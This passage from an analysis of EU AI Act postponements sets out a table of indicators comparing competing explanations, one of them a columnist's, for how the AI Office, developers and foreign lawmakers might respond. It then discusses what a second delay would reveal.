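| Reasons for further changes | Specific faults that officials have found in the rules | Competitiveness or trade threats, even if the standards are ready | The same problems with standards and overlapping procedures |
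| The AI Office's treatment of frontier developers | It moves on to evaluations or penalties when answers are inadequate | It keeps asking questions but accepts breaches | No change because of the Omnibus |
| Developers' safety work | They keep up costly tests that only the EU requires | They cut those tests first and keep the paperwork | No change because of the Omnibus |
| Reactions to a breach | The company defends itself, and others demand an explanation | Few people treat it as a breach | Companies and regulators disagree about what the rule means |
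| Other countries' lawmakers | They copy the EU's revised dates or its standards | They cite the delay as a reason to drop their own bills | They avoid copying the Act because it is hard to use |

The entries on frontier models in Raposo's column are inferences, since she writes mostly about high-risk systems.

A second postponement would not settle the argument unless the reasons for it were clear. If the standards were still missing in late 2027, Raposo could say she had predicted it, and defenders of the first delay could still cite practical difficulties. If the standards were ready and the EU delayed the duties anyway, their case would look much weaker, and frontier developers would have better reason to expect that the EU could delay their duties too.
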